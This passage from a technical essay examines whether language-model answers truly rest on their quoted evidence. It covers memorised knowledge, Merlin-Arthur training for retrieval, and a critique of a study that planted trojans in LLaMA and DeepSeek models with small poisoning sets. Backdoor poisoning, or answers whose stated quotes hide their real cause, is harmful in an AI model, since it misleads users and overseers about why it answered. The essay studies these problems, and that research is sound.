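Giving GPT-4 only the marked evidence resembles the second call of the two-call program, except that people chose the passages. On four of the five tasks, GPT-4 was more accurate with this evidence than with the whole text. But WikiAttack has marked evidence only for comments that annotators considered attacks, so an empty selection reveals the label, just as a selector's choices can. On MultiRC, which does not have this problem, GPT-4 was slightly less accurate with the evidence alone than with the whole text.

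### When the model already has the answer

Without the evidence marked by annotators, GPT-4 still answered 66.3% of the MultiRC items correctly. In the sentence-by-sentence experiments on the same dataset, always giving the more common answer would have scored 57.2%. Some of the difference may come from evidence the annotators did not mark, and some from what the model learned in training.

Suppose someone asks where Super Bowl 50 took place, and the only quote is "Super Bowl 50 took place on February 7, 2016." A language model may correctly answer "Santa Clara" because its training data included that fact. In the two-call program, the structural guarantee still holds, since no other part of the document reached the second call. But the answer did not come from the quote, and a user who knows the answer is right may not notice.

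Removing or altering the quote can reveal this:

| What the second call receives | Answer based on the quote | Answer based on training |
|---|---|---|
| A quote that names Santa Clara | Santa Clara | Santa Clara |
| No quote | "I can't tell" | Santa Clara |
| The same quote with "Denver" instead | Denver | Santa Clara |

*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison, with a baseline that retrieves no documents and a test in which the retrieved passages contradict the correct answer. However, its goal is to train models to resist misleading passages. This resistance is useful against hostile text, but the stronger it is, the less a model's quotes explain its answers. For example, a model that answers "Santa Clara" when its only quote says "Denver" is relying on something the user cannot see.

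A genuine quote can also fail to fully support the claim attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, counting only quotes that passed an exact-match check. The quotes supported 36.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 62.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 79.0% of GPT-5-mini's under a strict standard, and 87.4%, 99.5% and 99.8% under a lenient one. Another language model judged the support, so the exact figures depend on its reliability. The gap between the two standards suggests that many claims went beyond their quotes. The extra content could have come from the model's training or from elsewhere in the source.

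### Merlin and Morgana with retrieved documents

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) tried to train a language model so that its answers depend on the documents it is given. They adapted the Merlin-Arthur game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model.

Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are two ways of hiding 60% of the retrieved text, not networks. The program hides one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin then hides the sentences whose absence leaves the correct answer most likely, while Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur trains on the original text and both altered versions. On Morgana's version, Arthur may either give the correct answer or refuse to answer.

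The table compares this with ordinary training for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Soundness is the share of cases in which Arthur avoids a wrong answer on Morgana's text, among questions he answers correctly from the full text. The last column gives the calculated minimum information passing from the text to the answer.

| Questions | Training | Accuracy on full text | Soundness | Information at least |
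|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Ordinary | 79% | 78% | 0.39 bits |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 80% | 97% | 0.59 bits |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 84% | 28% | 0 bits |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 92% | 0.35 bits |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 60% | 95% | 0.25 bits |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 63% | 93% | 0.61 bits |

The gain on HotpotQA is striking because that dataset contains no unanswerable questions from which a model could learn to refuse. On TriviaQA, however, a Qwen model's soundness was lower with Merlin-Arthur training (85%) than with ordinary training (92%).

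#### How much the bound guarantees

The information bound is weaker than it looks because it sets the ratio κ/α to 1 in the formula for an imperfect Morgana, although nobody has measured either constant for these texts. In Deiseroth and colleagues' example, 90% completeness and 90% soundness guarantee 0.28 bits. If κ/α were 6, as in the fish and fruit example with α = 1, the same test results would guarantee a precision of only 0.5, and therefore 0 bits.

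The published scores also cannot be calculated from the percentages printed beside them. For the smallest Llama model on TriviaQA, completeness is 99% and soundness is 91% after either kind of training, but the score is 0.03 after ordinary training and 0.29 after Merlin-Arthur training. The calculation may use the worse of two classes, as the original theorem does, but the table does not show this.

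A more basic problem is that a model can answer from knowledge it gained in training. A model that had memorised every answer and ignored the documents would answer correctly on both Merlin's text and Morgana's, so its completeness and soundness would both be 100%. The bound would then be a full bit of information, even though the documents had no effect on the answers. The experiments showed a sign of this kind of recall. Before Merlin-Arthur training, hiding some of the text with Morgana's method made the correct answer less likely, but hiding nearly all of it made the answer more likely again. Deiseroth and colleagues attribute this recovery to knowledge from earlier training, and it disappeared after Merlin-Arthur training.

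Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later account of the project published by the German company Aleph Alpha under the same main title, describes a stricter test. Arthur now has to refuse to answer when given Morgana's text, and even a correct answer counts as a failure. The memorising model would then have a soundness of 0%. The revised scores were between 0.55 and 0.6 on five of six dataset settings.

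Parcalabescu argues that a weak Morgana can only make the score too low. This is true if Morgana fails to hide the deciding sentence, because Arthur then answers correctly and counts as having failed. But if Morgana hides both that sentence and the text that would have led Arthur to a wrong answer, Arthur refuses easily and the score is too high.

#### A test on planning law

Aleph Alpha also tested a model on 100 legal questions about a hydrogen pipeline in Germany. The case file did not contain the answer to 22 of them. After Merlin-Arthur training, the company's model recognised 20 of the 22 as unanswerable, compared with 11 when the same model was trained on the same data without the Merlin-Arthur method. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16. The prompt allowed every system to refuse.

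The Merlin-Arthur model gave only five wrong verdicts on the 100 questions, but it must also have refused at least ten questions whose answers were in the file. Opus 4.8, the most accurate system overall, gave 15 wrong verdicts, so it got at most 85 questions right. The Merlin-Arthur model cannot have got more right than that, and its five wrong verdicts leave at least ten questions that it wrongly refused. These are the developer's own results, with one answer per question.

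Merlin cannot select evidence in everyday use because it needs the correct answer to do so. Arthur receives the user's question with all the retrieved text, so the training may make the answer depend more on that text without showing which sentences mattered. The score is an average over a test set and cannot show whether a particular answer came from the retrieved text, although Parcalabescu suggests that it applies to a single answer.

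### Explanations from models with a planted trojan

The choice between one call and two would matter more if the language model contained a trojan. In the one-call program, a trigger anywhere in the document could change the answer while the model still quoted *lovely ruby red*. In the two-call program, a trigger could act directly on the second call only if it were among the quotes, as with BadRNL, though a trigger anywhere in the document could still change which quotes the first call returns.

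*When Backdoors Speak* examines a simpler arrangement, in which the model explains a label it has already given. Ge and colleagues planted trojans in two language models, LLaMA 3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They tested both models on judging the sentiment of film reviews, and LLaMA also on recognising emotion in tweets and responding to harmful requests. The triggers were words, sentences or a grammatical structure. For film reviews, 50 poisoned examples among 500 clean ones were enough for the attacks to succeed at least 95% of the time.

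To get an explanation, the researchers gave the model a review and the start of a sentence to finish, such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". The explanation therefore comes after the label, and the design does not guarantee that the explanation gives the label's real cause.

GPT-4o rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the average overall scores for LLaMA on film reviews with a trigger word:

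| Model | Reviews without the trigger | Reviews with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 3.82 | 3.30 |
| Planted trojan | 4.09 | 1.96 |

Two human raters also found a large drop. With the trigger present, repeated explanations of the same label were less consistent, and about 17% of explanations happened to name the real cause, the trigger. Most of the others gave reasons that made little sense, such as that a harsh review was "polite and helpful". The model also attended less to the review and more to the words it had just written.

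The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in explanation quality comes from the trojan. The trigger made the model label negative reviews as positive, so it had to explain a false label. The model without a trojan was probably explaining correct labels in most cases. A fairer control would have that model explain the same false labels. If its explanations were just as poor, low quality would indicate a wrong label, not specifically a trojan.

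The same doubt affects Ge and colleagues' detector. They gave GPT-4o five labelled examples and asked whether new explanations came from a clean model or one with a trojan. It was right 97.5% of the time on film reviews with the same kind of trigger, 96.5% with a sentence as the trigger, and 82% on tweets. But the examples included the reviews as well as the explanations, and all three trojan examples contained the trigger word, so GPT-4o could have relied on an odd word or a label that contradicted the review. The result with the sentence trigger suggests that it did more than memorise one word, but it could still have detected the out-of-place sentence.

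Ge and colleagues did not test models that select a rationale before predicting. Their detector would probably be less useful against a trojan in the selector, because the rationale would be text from the review instead of a poorly written explanation.
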